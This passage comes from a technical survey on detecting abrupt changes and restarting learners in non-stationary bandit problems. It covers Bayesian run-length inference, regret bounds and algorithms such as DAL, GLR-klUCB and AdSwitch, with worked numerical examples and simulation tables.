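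Stalford's approach has an advantage over deletion when the state has several components. In the missile problem, thrust and guidance settings jump but position does not. Uncertainty about position therefore grows only because of the tracking error that built up before the agent detected the maneuver, and the agent keeps much of what it had learned.

### Belief about when the last change happened

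Probabilities can become as slow to change as variances. For an agent that considers only two click rates, 0.6 and 0.4, the logarithm of the odds is the plain running total that CUSUM replaced. A long period at 0.6 therefore makes the probability of 0.4 tiny, and it recovers as slowly as the total does. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, reports that computer rounding often turned such tiny probabilities into exact zeros, which no later evidence could raise.

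Willsky's remedy was to set a minimum probability for each model, and values between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ worked about equally well. With a minimum of 10⁻³, the agent in the click example reaches even odds about 85 observations after the drop. Like CUSUM's reset at zero, the minimum limits how much evidence against a change the agent can accumulate.

Bayesian online change-point detection does this without an added floor because its model includes the possibility of change. Adams and MacKay derived the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). Fearnhead and Liu derived it independently the same year, according to Mellor and Shapiro (2013), whose *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* applies it to bandits.

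The agent assigns a probability to every possible run length r, the number of observations since the last change. At each step, the run either grows by one or ends, in which case r returns to zero. The probability that it ends is the hazard rate H. A constant hazard of 1/λ means that changes come every λ observations on average, however long the current run has lasted. When a new observation x arrives, the agent updates a weight w for each run length:

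w_new(r + 1) = w_old(r) × p(x | r) × (1 − H)

w_new(0) = Σᵣ w_old(r) × p(x | r) × H,

where p(x | r) is the probability of x as predicted from the last r observations alone. For r = 0 the prediction comes from the agent's prior, its belief before it had seen any data. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. To predict the next observation, the agent averages the predictions of all run lengths, weighted by these probabilities.

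Suppose that an agent has seen 10,000 observations with mean 0 and variance 1. Its hazard rate is 1/1,000, and it expects the mean after a change to be normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The next observation is 5. Under the long run, the probability density of that value is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, while under a new run it is 0.035. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 24 to 1 in favor of a change, or a probability of 96%. (This ignores other possible change times, which hardly affect the result.)

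The agent's belief about the mean now has two parts. One, with a weight of 96%, is centered around 4.95 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is still concentrated at 0. The standard deviation of the combined belief has grown more than a hundredfold, from 0.01 to about 1.4, although the agent has deleted nothing and no threshold has triggered an alarm.

If the next observation is also 5, the old run's probability becomes negligible. If it is 0, the probability of a recent change falls from 96% to about 4%, and the agent again relies almost entirely on its long record. An agent that had fully restarted after the first surprising value would have discarded that record because of an outlier. Averaging over run lengths therefore acts as a soft restart, which the agent can reverse while the evidence is still inconclusive.

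In practice, a soft restart does not stay reversible for long. The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones once their combined probability is below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. After a second observation of 5, the old run would be far below that threshold, and dropping it would make the restart permanent.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements from drilling a well, with λ set to 250. The probable run length dropped to zero at abrupt changes in the mean, which reflect layers of rock, and the variance of the predictions rose immediately afterward. They used this and two other examples to illustrate the method, but didn't measure detection delays or compare it with another method.

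Later work has kept the same recursion. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) averages over run lengths to make predictions robust to changes, and *BLAST* (2025) adapts the recursion to sequences of images.

The agent still has to choose the hazard rate and the prior. With a hazard rate of 1/10,000 in the example, the probability of a change after the first observation of 5 is about 70% instead of 96%. A vaguer prior about the new mean also makes the agent slower to detect a change. With the original hazard rate but a prior standard deviation of 100 instead of 10, the probability is about 73%, because the agent spreads its prediction for a new run over so many values that each gets little weight.

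### The same widening, opposite behavior

Some agents represent their uncertainty as a set of models that the data have not ruled out, known as an ambiguity set. This is common when actions move the agent between states, such as places on a map, and the agent doesn't know the probabilities of these transitions. Suppose an action can lead to any of S states, and after n trials the agent has recorded how often each one followed. Its set contains every distribution p that satisfies

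Σₛ |p(s) − p̂(s)| ≤ √( 2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / n ),

where p̂(s) is the observed frequency of state s. The sum on the left is the L1 distance between the two distributions. An inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 implies that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the distribution has stayed the same throughout.

For ten states and δ = 0.05, the L1 radius of the set is 0.045 after 10,000 trials and 1.41 after ten. Half the L1 distance between two distributions is the probability that has to move between states to turn one into the other. The set therefore includes distributions that differ from the observed frequencies by up to about 2% of the probability after 10,000 trials, and up to about 70% after ten. With fewer than five trials, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set contains every distribution.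 To enlarge the set again after an alarm, the agent only has to discard old trials, which lowers n.

An optimistic agent plans for the best model in the set, much as the UCB rule does with its confidence intervals, while a pessimistic, or robust, agent plans for the worst. Suppose one action has led to a state worth 100 on 80% of trials and to worthless states on the rest, and the agent can instead stay where it is for a guaranteed 50. After 10,000 trials, the first action is worth between about 78 and 82 across the models in the set, so both agents choose it.

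Now a false alarm makes both agents keep only the last ten trials, eight of which were successful. The action's value could be anywhere from about 10 to 100. The optimistic agent takes the action again and gradually narrows its set. The pessimistic agent compares 10 with 50 and doesn't take the action. At the same success rate, it would need 46 more trials, for a total of 56, before the worst case rose above 50. Unless something else makes it try the action, its set never narrows and it loses 30 per step indefinitely.

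The pessimistic agent does better if the alarm is genuine. Suppose the success rate has fallen to 10% and one of the ten retained trials succeeded. The pessimistic agent retreats at once and loses nothing. The optimistic agent needs about 22 more trials before the best case falls below 50, and it loses about 40 on each, or around 880 in total. The pessimistic agent's loss from a false alarm exceeds that total after 30 steps and keeps growing.

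With these numbers, optimism is the better response to an uncertain alarm, provided the agent can tolerate every failure. If a failed trial could wreck a vehicle or injure a patient, 22 failures may be too many, and the agent may have no safe way to find out whether the alarm was false.

Here an overly wide set stops a pessimistic agent from trying the arm that has become best, just as an overly narrow interval stopped a UCB agent in the first section. Widening an agent's uncertainty restores learning only if the agent then collects the data needed to narrow it again.

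### How far to widen

The variance of a single estimate is simple enough for an exact answer. Suppose that the noise has variance 1, the old estimate has variance P, and the true value jumps by Δ. Immediately afterward, the agent decides to treat the old estimate as worth m observations. After k new observations, the mean squared error is

( m²(Δ² + P) + k ) / (m + k)².

This is smallest when m = 1/(Δ² + P), whatever the value of k, so the agent should add the square of the jump to its old variance. The agent should barely widen its uncertainty if the jump is much smaller than the current standard error, and come close to a full restart if the jump is large.

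The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) 25 observations after the response, for an agent that had 10,000 observations beforehand.

| Old estimate counts as | Jump of 1 | Jump of 0.2 | No jump (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 observations (no widening) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 25 observations | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1 observation | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
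| 0 observations (full restart) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Giving the old estimate the weight of 25 observations is the best choice for a jump of 0.2, and it halves the error that a false alarm causes. But after a jump of 1, it leaves an error more than twice that of a full restart. An agent can use the GLR test's estimate of the jump to choose the weight, but that estimate tends to be too large when the alarm is raised, for the same reason that the retained average overestimates the change.

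The agent can also vary how much it widens its uncertainty. In exponential forgetting, it multiplies 1/P by a factor λ slightly below 1 before adding each new observation. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the hazard rate.) With a fixed λ this is passive forgetting, but Lai and Bernstein also describe variable-rate versions in which λ changes from step to step. An agent could keep λ at 1 in normal times and use 0.0025 for one step after a strong alarm, which reduces the effective number of observations from 10,000 to 25. After a weak alarm, it could hold λ at 0.99 for the next hundred observations, which reduces the effective number from 10,000 to about 3,700. It could return λ to 1 sooner if the evidence of a change weakens.

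When an agent estimates several unknowns and its inputs reveal nothing about one of them, gradual forgetting keeps removing information about that unknown with no new data to replace it. *Adaptive Observers for MIMO Discrete-Time LTI Systems* (2022) warns that estimates may then drift and grow without bound. Instead of forgetting gradually, its method resets the covariance to its starting value whenever the variance in any direction falls below a limit, whether or not anything has changed.

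Lai and Bernstein describe two ways to control forgetting. Exponential resetting pulls the covariance toward a level the designer chooses, so without informative data the uncertainty grows only to that level. Directional forgetting removes old information only about the combinations of unknowns that the latest data bear on. This method prevents uncertainty from growing without limit, but the agent stays fully confident about whatever it has stopped observing.

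### When the old conditions return

A restart assumes that the old data are useless after a change. Adams and MacKay build this assumption into their model by making the parameters after each change independent of all earlier ones. If the stream returns to a mean that the agent once knew precisely, the agent has to learn it again from the prior.

The loss can be large when conditions alternate. Suppose a website's click rate switches between a weekday value and a weekend value, with 500 observations in each period. An agent that restarts at every switch never has more than 500 relevant observations, so its confidence radius never falls below 0.061. If it kept a separate record for each condition, it would have 5,000 observations of each after ten weekday and ten weekend periods, and a radius of 0.019.

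Willsky's multiple-model method avoids relearning by running a separate Kalman filter for each condition the designer expects. When an old condition returns, only the probabilities of the models have to change. While a condition is absent, its filter's estimate can become badly wrong, because the filter keeps processing data that don't fit its model. Willsky therefore resets a filter that is likely to diverge once its model's probability falls below a threshold such as 10⁻², replacing its estimate with that of the most probable model.

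An agent that can't list the conditions in advance could archive its estimate at each alarm, then compare later data with the archive to identify which record applies. Telling a click rate of 0.6 from one of 0.55 with odds of 20 to 1 takes nearly 600 observations on average, so a period of 500 might end before the agent had decided. Confusing two such similar rates does little harm at first, but if the agent adds the new data to the wrong record, the error will still be there when it uses that record again.

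An archive also helps after a false alarm, when conditions have not changed. If the new data are consistent with the archived estimate, the agent can merge the two and recover most of the precision it lost in the restart.

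## Bandit algorithms that restart when a change is detected

A bandit algorithm that restarts on detection has three main parts. A stationary learner, such as UCB, picks arms as if reward distributions never changed. A detector tests the rewards for a change, and a restart rule determines what the agent discards after an alarm. Most of these algorithms also schedule trials of arms the learner would otherwise not play, which is called forced exploration, because the detector can't detect a change in an arm that the agent never plays.

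### Detection Augmented Learning, step by step

Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), the wrapper by Gerogiannis and colleagues that the first section introduced, keeps these parts separate. The user supplies a stationary learner, a detector such as the GLR test, the horizon T and a set of actions to monitor. In the simplest case, the monitored actions are all the arms. The agent then works in cycles:

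1. It plays each monitored action once. The detector keeps a separate record of rewards for each action and tests a record whenever it grows.
2. For the rest of the cycle, the learner chooses the actions and learns from their rewards.
3. If the detector signals a change in any record, the agent deletes all the records, starts a fresh copy of the learner and begins a new cycle.

The length of a cycle depends on α, the fraction of rounds that are forced trials. With four arms and α = 0.04, the agent makes four forced trials, and then the learner chooses the arm for the next 96 rounds.

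This global restart happens even if the best arm has not changed. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in a version of the method for ordinary bandits, in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*. They argue that determining whether the best arm has changed is about as hard as learning the problem again, so an agent gains little by waiting to find out.

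In the version of DAL that the theory covers, the detector uses only the rewards from forced trials, and the learner uses only the remaining rewards. This wastes data but simplifies the proof. Restart times then depend only on the forced trials, so the learner's problem is an ordinary stationary one between a restart and the next change, and any guarantee it has for such problems still applies.

When there are many actions, monitoring all of them is impractical but often unnecessary. In a linear bandit, each action has a list of features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every action. With 100 actions and ten features, the agent can monitor only ten actions, provided that none of their feature lists is a weighted sum of the others. If the mean rewards of those ten stay the same, so do those of the other 90.

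The trials needed to detect a change also depend on what feedback the agent gets. Suppose it picks three of eight items and sees only their total reward. A set of trials that includes every item may still miss a change, because a rise in one item's value can cancel a fall in another's. DAL therefore monitors eight triples whose totals together determine the value of every item.

When actions are continuous, the agent monitors a grid of them and relies on the reward varying smoothly between grid points. The grid spacing limits which changes the agent can detect. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the spacing to suit the smallest change would require prior knowledge, which the method is supposed to avoid.

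### The four sources of regret

For an ordinary bandit with A arms and N changes, Huang and colleagues prove a bound whose terms separate the causes of regret:

R ≤ (N + 1) · R_L( T/(N + 1) ) [relearning]
 + C · Σₖ dₖ [delay]
 + C · ( αT + (N + 1)A ) [forced exploration]
 + C · T · ( A(N + 1)δ_F + Nδ_D ) [failures].

Here R_L(n) is the most the learner can lose over n rounds without a change, C is the largest possible loss in one round, and dₖ is the number of rounds allowed for detecting the kth change. δ_F is the probability of a false alarm on one arm during one stationary segment, and δ_D is the probability of a late detection.

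The relearning term arises because N changes divide the run into N + 1 segments, and the agent starts from nothing in each. A good learner's worst-case regret over n rounds grows roughly like √(An). For a fixed total length, the sum of these square roots is largest when the segments are equal, which gives

(N + 1) · √( AT/(N + 1) ) = √( A(N + 1)T ).

Nine changes therefore multiply the worst-case cost of learning by √10, or about 3.2.

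More forced exploration shortens the detection delay but takes up more rounds. Suppose there are two arms and four changes in a million rounds, and the detector needs 200 observations of the changed arm after each change. If the agent spends a fraction α of rounds on forced trials, split evenly between the arms, it makes 1,000,000α forced trials. Collecting 200 observations of one arm takes 400/α rounds, so the four delays add up to 1,600/α rounds. The sum of forced trials and delay rounds is smallest at α = 0.04, when each is 40,000.

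If the horizon is four times as long, the best α is 0.02 and each loss doubles to 80,000 rounds, though that is a smaller share of the run. Each loss also doubles if there are 16 changes in the original million rounds. In general, if the detector needs d observations, both losses are √(NAdT) at the best α. Since d grows only like ln T, they have the same order as the relearning term, √(NT), up to logarithmic factors.

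The failure term contains the whole horizon T because the proof allows for the possibility that a false alarm leaves too few observations to detect the next change, after which the agent might never recover. In practice, a false alarm may cause only one unnecessary restart. Setting both δ_F and δ_D to T^(−γ), with γ above 1, makes failures rare enough that the term is at most of order ANT^(1−γ). This requires only a small increase in the detector's threshold, which grows with the logarithm of 1/δ_F.

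The best α depends on N, which the agent doesn't know. Besson and colleagues had already solved this problem in their own algorithm by using the number of restarts so far as a substitute. After k − 1 restarts, the fraction is

αₖ = α₀ √( kA ln T / T ),

where α₀ is a constant. The agent explores sparingly at first and more often as alarms accumulate. The kth delay is then proportional to 1/√k, and these delays add up to something proportional to √N, as they would have if the agent had known N from the start.

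Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For every algorithm, there is a problem with at most N changes on which its regret is at least (σ/27)√((A − 1)(N + 1)T), where σ bounds the noise. The problems in their proof all change at the same times, so this lower bound applies even to an agent that knows those times in advance. Under the conditions of the upper bound, not knowing the change times therefore worsens the worst-case regret rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

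For DAL, Gerogiannis and colleagues extend the argument to nine kinds of bandit problem. In a linear bandit with d features, for example, if DAL uses a learner whose regret is of order d√T in a stationary environment, its own regret is of order d√(NT), again ignoring logarithms.

### Changes must be large and far apart

The upper bound holds only if every change shifts the mean of at least one monitored action by at least some amount Δ. The agent doesn't need to know Δ, but the number of observations required before and after a change grows like 1/Δ².

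The changes must also be far enough apart for the agent to detect one and then collect a new baseline for detecting the next. Only forced trials are guaranteed to provide observations, so the required gap is of order √(T ln T) rounds. This limits the number of changes to order √(T/ln T).

The constants hidden in these orders are large. With two arms, a change of 0.2 in a click rate, a horizon of a million rounds and α₀ = 1, the schedule forces one trial of each arm every 381 rounds. The GLR guarantee from Huang and Veeravalli, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million, requires about 5,850 observations of the arm before the change. Collecting them through forced trials would take 2.2 million rounds, more than twice the length of the run. With a horizon of a billion rounds, the same calculation gives about 80 million rounds, well within the run. A larger α₀ would shorten the wait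 but require more forced trials.

### What earlier algorithms had to know

Researchers took more than a decade to remove the need for prior knowledge about the changes. Adapt-EvE, which Hartland and colleagues published in 2006, combined UCB with the Page–Hinkley test. Its restarts depended on the data instead of a schedule, but it had no regret guarantee, and users had to tune the test. Huang and colleagues count it among the methods that perform best only when the number or size of the changes is known.

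Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, added a theoretical analysis. Their algorithm, CUSUM-UCB, estimates an arm's mean from its first M observations, then runs a two-sided CUSUM test to detect shifts larger than ε. When the test detects a change, the algorithm resets only that arm. Choosing M, ε and the detection threshold requires knowing the size of the smallest change, and achieving the best regret rate also requires knowing the number of changes.

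Besson and colleagues later found mistakes in the analysis of CUSUM-UCB. The analysis applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the number of observations were fixed, but in a bandit problem that number depends on earlier rewards. This leaves the proof incomplete, but it doesn't mean that the algorithm performs badly.

M-UCB, which Cao, Wen, Kveton and Xie published in 2019, has a simpler test. It takes the last w observations of an arm, compares the average of the first half with that of the second, and resets all arms if the difference is too large. Like CUSUM-UCB, it requires knowing both the number of changes and the size of the smallest one.

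Besson and colleagues' algorithm, GLR-klUCB, removed both requirements. Users don't have to specify the smallest change, because of the GLR test, or know how many changes there will be, because of the rising exploration schedule. The learner is klUCB, a refinement of UCB that uses the KL divergence to compute tighter confidence bounds for rewards such as clicks. The guarantee still assumes well-separated changes, and the regret bound contains a factor of 1/Δ².

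AdSwitch, which Auer, Gajane and Ortner also published in 2019, achieves nearly the best possible regret without knowing N, and its guarantee needs no minimum separation. It gradually eliminates arms that seem inferior. For each arm still in use, it compares the average reward over every recent stretch with the average over every earlier stretch, and it restarts everything if any two differ too much. To check an eliminated arm, it picks a possible change size Δ at random and plays the arm about 1/Δ² times in a row. Playing the trials consecutively makes it easier to account for missed changes in the proof.

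This thoroughness requires a lot of computation. According to Besson and colleagues, the number of operations grows like AT⁴, compared with AT² for GLR-klUCB. For three arms and 5,000 rounds, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations instead of 75 million, ignoring constant factors and possible shortcuts.

| Algorithm | Learner and test | What the user must know about the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt-EvE | UCB, Page–Hinkley | number or size, for good tuning |
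| CUSUM-UCB | UCB, two-sided CUSUM | number and smallest size |
| M-UCB | UCB, two halves of a window | number and smallest size |
| GLR-klUCB | klUCB, GLR | neither |
| AdSwitch | elimination, all pairs of stretches | neither |
| DAL | any good stationary learner, GLR or similar | neither |

DAL made this line of work more general. GLR-klUCB uses the same record of rewards for its learner and its change-detection test, so its proof is specific to klUCB. Huang and colleagues, and then Gerogiannis and colleagues, separated the records, which made it possible to replace the learner without a new proof.

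### Simulations of the earlier algorithms

Besson and colleagues compared most of these algorithms on two problems, each with three arms and four evenly spaced changes. In Problem 1, only one arm changes each time, by at least 0.3. In Problem 2, all three arms change, and the largest shift at the mildest change point is 0.2. To make the comparison fair, they gave every UCB-based method the stronger klUCB learner. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs of 20,000 rounds.

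| Algorithm | Problem 1: regret | Restarts | Problem 2: regret | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts at the true change points | 84 | 4 | 95 | 4 |
| klUCB, no detection | 998 | 0 | 541 | 0 |
| Sliding window | 465 | 0 | 457 | 0 |
| M-UCB, w = 200 | 612 | 1.9 | 1,813 | 0 |
| M-UCB, w = 800 | 623 | 1.8 | 1,237 | 0.6 |
| CUSUM-UCB, ε = 0.1 | 646 | 5.0 | 520 | 8.6 |
| CUSUM-UCB, ε = 0.05 | 752 | 11.1 | 534 | 15.1 |
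| GLR-klUCB, global restarts | 460 | 2.1 | 443 | 4.0 |

M-UCB can perform badly when the user misjudges the size of the changes. At the recommended threshold, a window of 200 raises an alarm only if the two averages differ by at least about 0.46, while a window of 800 needs a difference of about 0.23. The shorter window therefore never raised an alarm in Problem 2. The agent still lost reward to forced exploration, and in total it lost more than three times as much as klUCB without a detector.

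CUSUM-UCB instead restarted too often, averaging 38.5 restarts in Problem 2 with ε = 0.05 and a longer run of 100,000 rounds. Since it resets one arm at a time, up to 12 restarts would have been correct, so most of its alarms were false. Its regret was still about half that of klUCB without detection (1,270 against 2,425).

GLR-klUCB had the lowest regret in both columns apart from the agent that knew the change points. The sliding window's regret was only slightly higher, but its length had been set using the true number of changes. In Problem 1, GLR-klUCB detected only about half of the changes, and its regret was about five times that of the agent that knew the change points.

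Much of that loss probably comes from forced exploration. On another set of randomly generated problems with five arms, GLR-klUCB with the full exploration schedule had a regret of 611, worse than the 515 of klUCB without detection. With a tenth of the exploration, its regret fell to 252. The best arm may never change in some of these problems, and then looking for changes only reduces reward.

AdSwitch did badly in the only comparison that was computationally feasible. Over 5,000 rounds of Problem 1, a simplified version had a regret of 1,339, compared with 199 for GLR-klUCB and 270 for klUCB. The test used one short horizon and a modified algorithm, but it suggests that an algorithm whose guarantee covers harder cases can have higher regret in easier ones.

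Besson and colleagues point out that their separation condition would hold in these two problems only for horizons much longer than 100,000, so their theorem doesn't cover the runs in which GLR-klUCB did well.

### What happens when changes come too fast

Huang and colleagues studied this situation more systematically. They simulated five arms over 100,000 rounds, with changes at random times and of random size between 0.1 and 0.4, and averaged the results over 2,000 runs. The table compares klUCB alone with klUCB inside their detection wrapper, which uses a GLR test. The last column shows the average number of changes missed in a row before the next detection.

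| Average gap between changes | Changes per run | Regret, klUCB alone | Regret with detection | Changes missed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 rounds | 3,164 | 19,556 | 13,247 | 17.7 |
| 316 rounds | about 316 | 16,292 | 6,191 | 3.3 |
| 10,197 rounds | 9.6 | 8,541 | 972 | 2.0 |

Detection removed nearly nine tenths of the regret when changes were rare, but only a third when a change came every 32 rounds. In the latter case, the combinations of learner and detector caught between 2% and 5.7% of the changes. With this GLR test the agent restarted about 176 times, or once every 570 rounds, so it probably benefited more from regular forgetting than from reacting to particular changes.

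The last column is relevant to the pessimistic step in the proof, where one missed change may ruin the rest of the run. In the simulations, the agents missed a few changes and then recovered. Detection also improved with a longer horizon, as the theory predicts. When changes were moderately rare, the share detected rose from 70% at 100,000 rounds to 97% at 10 million, and the false alarm rate fell from 2.3% to zero.

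### The 2026 tests of DAL

The extended version of DAL, from October 2026, covers the widest range of problems. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it on nine kinds of bandit, including linear problems, problems with continuous actions, and contextual bandits, where the agent receives information such as a user's profile before each choice. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, with about 9, 76 or 660 expected changes, and they averaged the results of 15 runs per setting. They also tested gradual drift, discussed in a later section.

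DAL had lower regret across these tests than the methods it was compared with, including some that receive information about the amount of change in advance and MASTER, another wrapper for arbitrary learners (see the section on reinforcement learning). DAL's advantage was largest with about nine changes and smaller with 660, when it failed to detect more of them.

The real-data tests used nine datasets. In one, the agent chose among 11 settings for fetching data into a processor's memory. Others involved click logs from Yahoo, online advertisements, stock prices, Covid-19 treatments and 190 pairs of industrial sensors. Some of the changes were artificial. For instance, the researchers inserted changes at random times in a benchmark built from the company Criteo's advertising data. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was presented at the ICML conference in 2026. An earlier version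 of the paper describes DAL's performance as the best on every dataset, while the October version says its results were the best or closely overlapped with the best.

None of the synthetic tests enforced the separation condition, and at this horizon none could have met it. When there is no context, DAL's schedule makes the first cycle last

2√(N_e T) · (ln T)²

rounds, where N_e is the number of monitored actions. For T = 50,000 this is about 52,000 × √N_e, which is longer than the whole run even if the agent monitors a single action. Each monitored action therefore gets just one forced trial before the first alarm, and the GLR test can't detect a change from one observation. The contextual tests come no closer to meeting the condition, because every combination of context and action needs its own record, and there were 1,000 contexts.

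DAL detected changes anyway because its detector also used the learner's own rewards in the experiments. The experiments also set the false-alarm probability per record to 1/√T, or about 0.0045 for T = 50,000 rounds, whereas the theorem requires less than 1/T, or 0.00002. Both choices are sensible in practice, but the tested algorithm therefore differs from the one in the theorem, so the results neither confirm the √(NT) guarantee nor are explained by it.

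Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest why missed changes may do little harm. A long stationary segment allows time to detect the change, while a short one limits the agent's loss, which is at most proportional to the segment's length. They put the boundary between short and long at around √(T/k) rounds after k restarts, ignoring logarithmic factors. If every change led to a restart, these lengths would add up to about 2√(NT) over N changes, the same order as the guarantee.

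A missed change, however, doesn't increase k. If the agent missed most of the changes, the dividing line would stay near √T, and the regret from N short segments could reach N√T. For 76 changes in 50,000 rounds, that is about 17,000, compared with 3,900 if every change triggered a restart. A missed change also leaves the detector with a baseline that mixes old and new rewards, which can hide the next change. Huang and colleagues leave the analysis of these successive missed changes to future work.

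The simulations suggest that long cascades are uncommon when changes are large and not too frequent. They provide less evidence about small changes, which take far longer to detect. The abrupt-change tests of DAL used new reward parameters drawn independently at every change, which usually produces large shifts.

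## Why the agent must keep testing options it has rejected

A change detector can test only the rewards an agent collects, and a good bandit algorithm soon collects very few from arms that look bad. The agent therefore detects when the arm it is playing gets worse, but it may miss a rejected arm becoming the best one.

Suppose UCB is choosing between two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. In Garivier and Moulines' simulations, the bonus is √(ln t / (2n)), where t is the round and n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. Ignoring noise and the better arm's small bonus, UCB tries the worse arm whenever that arm's bonus exceeds 0.2, which keeps its n at about 12.5 ln t. By round 100,000, the agent has tried the worse arm 144 times and lost only 29 in reward. But n rises by one only when t grows by about 8%, so the next trial may be 8,300 rounds away. If the worse arm's mean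 rises to 0.8 just after a trial, the agent loses 0.2 per round, or about 1,660 before the next trial. No detector can shorten this wait, because it has no new rewards from that arm to test.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

Garivier and Moulines proved that every algorithm faces this trade-off. If an algorithm has regret R over T rounds on a problem that never changes, then under mild conditions there is a problem with at most two changes on which its regret is at least cT/R, where c doesn't depend on T.

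*Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* (Jones, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) presents Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook version for two arms, in which c is 1/22 and T has to be large enough. If the gap between the arms is Δ = 0.2, the noise has variance 1, and R = 200 over a million rounds, the agent tries the worse arm 1,000 times on average.

1. Divide the run into 2ΔR = 80 blocks of 12,500 rounds. In at least one block, the agent tries the worse arm no more than 12.5 times on average.
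2. Construct a second problem that is identical except in that block, where the worse arm's mean rises by 2Δ = 0.4. The arm is now the better one by 0.2, until its mean falls back at the end of the block.
3. Each trial of the arm in that block adds 0.4²/2 = 0.08 to the KL divergence between the two problems, so 12.5 trials add up to 1. This is too little evidence to tell the problems apart reliably. In the first problem the agent almost never plays the arm for half the block, so in the second it has at least an 18% chance of failing to do so.
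4. If it fails, it loses 0.2 in at least 6,250 rounds, or 1,250 in total. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 230, which is roughly T/(22R).

If an agent tried the worse arm twice as often, its regret would be 400 on the unchanging problem, but the lower bound on its regret on the changing problem would fall to about 115. In general, the product of the two regrets is at least T/22. An algorithm can have regret of order √T on both problems, but one with regret of order ln T on the unchanging problem can't guarantee order √T on the changing one.

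The conflict becomes clear only over long runs. With a gap of 0.2, the lowest regret a generally reliable algorithm can achieve on the unchanging problem is about 10 ln T for large T. The table shows what such an algorithm must lose on at least one changing problem.

| Rounds T | Regret with no change, 10 ln T | Minimum regret on some changing problem | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 138 | 329 | 1,000 |
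| 100 million | 184 | 24,700 | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 230 | 1.97 million | 100,000 |

The agent in this argument has difficulty detecting the change because it doesn't try the right arm often enough. The size of the change isn't the problem, since it stays the same as T grows. Besson and colleagues suggest trying every arm about once every √(AT/N) rounds, where A is the number of arms and N is the number of changes. With ten arms and four changes in a million rounds, the agent would try each arm about once every 1,600 rounds, however bad the arm looks.

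### Scheduling the trials

The simplest schedule is uniform random exploration, which CUSUM-UCB uses. The agent picks an arm at random in a fixed fraction of rounds. With four arms and a fraction of 4%, it tries each arm this way every 100 rounds on average, but about one in twenty of the gaps between these trials lasts 300 rounds or more. Round-robin exploration tries the arms in a fixed order, so the gap is always 100 rounds.

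The best fraction of rounds to spend on round-robin exploration depends on the number of changes. GLR-klUCB and DAL estimate that number from their own alarms, so their round-robin rate rises with each restart. The rate never falls, so an agent that has many alarms early keeps exploring heavily even if the environment later becomes stable.

*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) instead lowers the rate of forced trials the longer the agent goes without an alarm. After u rounds without an alarm, the agent waits about (A/a)√u rounds between sessions in which it tries every arm once, where a is a constant. With four arms and a = 10, the sessions are 40 rounds apart after 10,000 rounds and 400 rounds apart after a million. Forced trials take up about 20,000 of those million rounds.

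This schedule doesn't require knowing N. A stationary segment of length s requires about 2a√s forced trials, and over N + 1 segments these add up to at most 2a√((N + 1)T), which is the right order. But the schedule makes detection slow after a long period without an alarm. If the detector needs 200 observations of an arm, it takes about 9,600 rounds to detect a change that comes 10,000 rounds after the last alarm, and about 82,000 if the change comes after a million. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that existing algorithms generally had lower regret with this schedule than with uniform exploration.

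AdSwitch checks an eliminated arm for a change of size ε with a probe, a run of about 1/ε² trials, so large changes take few trials to detect. *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that if an arm is worse than the best by Δ, the agent can ignore improvements smaller than Δ, because they would not make that arm the best.

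In each round, AdSwitch starts a probe for a change of size ε with a probability of about ε√(ℓ/(AT)), where ℓ is the number of changes detected so far. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the table applies this rule to an arm 0.1 worse than the best, with A = 10 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and ℓ = 4.

| Change sought | Trials per probe | Average rounds between probes | Trials per 100,000 rounds | Most the agent loses while waiting, on average |
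|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 15,800 | 632 | 1,580 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 7,900 | 316 | 1,580 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 3,950 | 158 | 1,580 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1,980 | 79 | 1,580 |

The last column is constant because a change twice as large causes up to twice as much loss per round, but the agent checks for it twice as often. Since the number of trials halves from each row to the next, checking for every size of change takes less than twice as many trials as checking for the smallest alone.

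Two later algorithms avoid some of the restarts but still have to sample rejected arms. ArmSwitch, from *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazic, 2022), restarts only when it has eliminated every arm, which suggests that the best arm has changed. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), who present the other algorithm in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, prove that regret need depend only on how often the best arm changes, even if the agent doesn't know that number.

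### Learning where to probe

A round-robin schedule tests every monitored action equally often, even when one of them shows signs of a change. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore tried a version of DAL that learns which actions to test in some of its forced trials.

The test used linear bandits with ten monitored actions. The agent divides its forced trials into blocks of 15 and begins each block by trying every monitored action once. It then assigns each of the other five trials to the action with the highest score, which is the action's GLR statistic divided by its number of observations, plus a bonus for actions whose evidence varies a lot. An action suspected of having changed can therefore receive six trials in a block, four times its round-robin share of 1.5, while the others may receive only one.

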